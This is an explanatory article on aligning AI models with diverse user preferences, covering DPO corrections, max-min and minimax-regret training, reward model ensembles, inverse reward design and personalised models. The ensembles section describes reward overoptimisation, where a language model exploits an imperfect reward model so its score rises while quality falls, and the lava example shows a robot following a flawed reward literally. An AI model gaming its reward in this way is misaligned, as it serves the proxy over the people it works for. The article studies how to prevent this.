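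Developers can do much better with a little more information about annotators. If they can link two answers from the same person, they can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of user labels every comparison, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an exact method, which learns only from the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose three types favour one response over another with odds of 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. When all three agree, the odds that they chose the first response are 8 to 3. Multiplying the odds is equivalent to adding the types' differences in reward, and developers need that sum to calculate the average.

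An experiment tested this method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained model's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The method wastes a lot of data, but the paper proves that with more than three types, no consistent loss function of this kind can use the disagreements. A developer can avoid the waste by training a reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the data.

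These corrections aim at the average, so they lead to a compromise only when that compromise has the highest average. Other methods deliberately protect the minority.

### Training for the worst-off group

An early example is max-min training. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort annotators into groups without using group labels. The program starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person. When the program trains the language model, it checks at each step which group has the lowest expected reward and improves the model for that group.

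In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short.

A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the annotators. With ten majority annotators for every minority one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often the trained language models beat the original model, by each group's standards, for three pairs of groups:

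| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data: majority | Single reward, 10:1 data: minority | Max-min: majority group | Max-min: minority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% | 45.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% | 45.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The majority seems to have lost nothing, since its largest loss compared with single-reward models trained on other mixes was about one percentage point, too small to mean much in a test with 50 prompts. But this result depends on which actions are available. A review can be both positive and short, so the groups were hardly in conflict.

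When preferences genuinely conflict, max-min training makes the majority worse off. Suppose the majority values the long summary at 10 and the short one at 0, the minority values them the other way round, and both groups value the medium one at 5.5. Max-min training favours the medium summary, which is worth 4.5 points less than the long one to each member of the majority and 5.5 points more to each member of the minority. If the majority is 60% of users, choosing the medium summary over the long one lowers the average from 6 to 5.5. If it is 95%, the average falls from 9.5 to 5.5, because the rule doesn't take group size into account. For the same reason, a handful of careless or hostile annotators could have as much influence as everyone else if the program sorted them into their own group.

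Max-min training also compares reward levels that the data don't determine. If we add 10 points to all of the minority's scores, long, medium and short summaries are worth 10, 15.5 and 20 to them. Their choices stay the same, but the long summary now gives both groups 10, and max-min training selects it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* rules out max-min as a well-defined goal for this sort of reason. A developer can set a baseline by convention, for example by scoring the original model's average response as zero, but different conventions can lead to different models.

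### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret avoids the baseline problem because adding 10 points to all of the minority's scores doesn't change their regrets. The medium summary still has the smallest maximum regret, at 4.5.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024; final version 2026) applies this idea to DPO. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the method estimates the mix of annotator types and a way of responding for each type, then chooses the policy that minimizes the largest regret across the types. In the example with three summaries, the majority loses the same 4.5 points as under max-min training. The two methods can differ when one group gets little from any response, as maximin and minimax regret did for the homesick traveller.

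Comparing regret across groups still requires a common scale, but the Bradley–Terry model measures each group's rewards relative to the randomness of that group's choices. People who choose more consistently therefore appear to care more, and their regrets get more weight, even if they are only better at deciding.

The types are hard to recover from sparse data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types under fairly mild conditions, and that having annotators choose the best of three responses can also work. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that training needs three-way comparisons.

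Users' preferences may also differ from the annotators'. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions of DPO that train the model for the worst case within a range of possible preferences around the recorded ones.

### Several reward models instead of one

Pessimism can also guard against errors in the reward model itself. A language model that optimises hard enough against an imperfect reward model finds responses that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores. One version uses the lowest score, and another takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models.

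Suppose three reward models score a familiar response 6, 6 and 5.8, and an unusual one 9, 9 and 4. Choosing by average score selects the unusual response, by 7.3 to 5.9, while choosing by lowest score selects the familiar one, by 5.8 to 4.

In the experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. When the language model generated several responses and the best-scoring one was kept, ensembles improved the result by up to about 30% over single reward models. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain was up to about 75%. Simple averaging still led to overoptimisation with those noisy labels, but the two cautious versions didn't. With reinforcement learning, the cautious versions needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to eliminate overoptimisation.

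The method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward models. It splits the data into separate parts, trains a DPO model on each, and generates each response in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives it, after a correction for each model's scale. Suppose, ignoring the correction, that one model gives the long, medium and short summaries probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The minimum is above zero only for the medium summary, so the combined system always produces that one. To generate a response, the program draws from one model and accepts the draw with a probability that depends on the minimum. Here it would reject 60% of the draws, so disagreement between the models also slows generation. The method improved on ordinary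 DPO for three models with seven or eight billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

If the developer splits the data at random, this is not a compromise between groups, though the example makes it look like one. Each part then contains the same mix of annotators, so all the models learn to favour the majority. They differ mainly because each was trained on limited data. The pessimism deprives the majority of some good but unfamiliar responses without protecting the minority. A developer who wanted to protect the minority could split the data by annotator group instead, but would first have to identify the groups.

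### One designer and unforeseen lava

Written goals leave things out even when there is only one person to satisfy. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in a world of dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that real terrain may contain lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive through the lava.

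Their robot instead assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well in her test world:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the test world)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot learns a lot about grass from her choice. But the test world has no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores or favours it, and the robot learns nothing about lava.

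A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose the direct route is worth 8 plus the value of crossing one lava square, and the detour is worth 6. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route has an expected value of 8, so this robot takes it. The paper's robot instead samples possible reward functions and chooses the route with the best worst case. The direct route's worst case is −2, so the robot takes the detour.

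In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered the lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings per square. The task was much harder when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could easily mistake lava for a target.

The planner worked better when it took the worst case separately at each step rather than over the whole route, because no single sampled reward function then had to supply the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. The robot also needed a reference point for measuring rewards. If the designer describes the terrain so that one action scores zero under every reward function, a worst-case planner takes that action unless the alternative is better under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in the test world worked best, which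 in effect made the robot prefer what was familiar.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold it had never seen before. An averaging robot with better credences might do just as well. If unfamiliar terrain is much more likely to ruin a robot than to enrich its owner, the average value of the unknown square is negative, so a robot maximising expected value would also take the detour. The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid the square without that knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to better results, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) developed that approach.

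### More than one model

A developer who can offer several models may not need a compromise. If the program can identify who wants long summaries and who wants short ones, it can give each group the length it prefers, so both get 10 and nobody has to accept a medium one.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that some studies find full personalisation better than a single model, while others find that ordinary models do as well or better. Kang attributes this to differences in how varied the users are. He assumes that all users judge responses by the same underlying features but weigh them differently. If everyone weighed length and formality in the same proportion, the program could never separate the two features using their choices, and it might misjudge what suits a particular user. Kang proves that with enough variety in the features that affect the best response,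 a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Without that variety, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

A small set of models may capture most of the benefit. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who must prepare a few policies in advance and choose one after learning which situation they are in. A rescue team, for instance, may have time to practise only two plans for a dozen possible patterns of blocked roads. The paper's program searches for the best way to group the situations and, for each group, the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

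On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret the most. In a power-management problem with six possible environments, the best single policy had a maximum regret of 5.92, and two policies reduced it to zero. In a small maze with seven possible layouts of holes, regret fell from 1 to zero. These problems involve uncertain environments, not users with different tastes. The planner also always learns which environment it faces before choosing a policy, so a chatbot that has to guess its user's type would gain less.

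Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a small set of reward functions without knowing who the annotators are. The share of reward functions that rank one response above another must match the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 60–40, a single reward function can match only one group's preference, so its squared error is at least 0.16. Two functions that rank the responses in opposite orders, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. A set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε, and a developer can drop extreme reward functions without losing much accuracy.

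The benefit to users depends on how the developer uses the resulting models. Letting people choose a model can give everyone what they want. In the 60–40 case, picking one at random in proportion to its weight gives a user the right model only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for always using the majority's model. Random choice keeps the responses varied, which suits story-writing better than medical advice. The system can also show several responses side by side or merge them into one, though merging produces a compromise again.

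### Minorities and unlikely hypotheses

Suppose 90% of users want the long summary, 10% want the short one, and the medium summary is worth 5.5 to everyone. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's point about making some people bear losses for the benefit of others gives the developer a reason to choose the medium summary for the sake of the 10%, even though it lowers the average.

That reason no longer applies if the model is instead 90% sure that one particular person wants the long summary. For that person, the long summary has an expected value of 9 and the medium one has 5.5. There may still be other reasons to allow for the unlikely hypothesis, such as very high stakes, as in the lava example, or the developer having good reason to distrust the credences.

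A widely used model blurs this distinction. In each conversation, it may be serving one person whose wishes are unknown, and betting on the most common preference may be the best it can do for a randomly chosen user. But if the model can't tell users apart and always makes the same bet, the same 10% of people are served badly in every conversation they have. The developer who chooses this policy is deciding who those people are, so the case for protecting a minority applies to the policy even though it doesn't apply to a hypothesis about one user.
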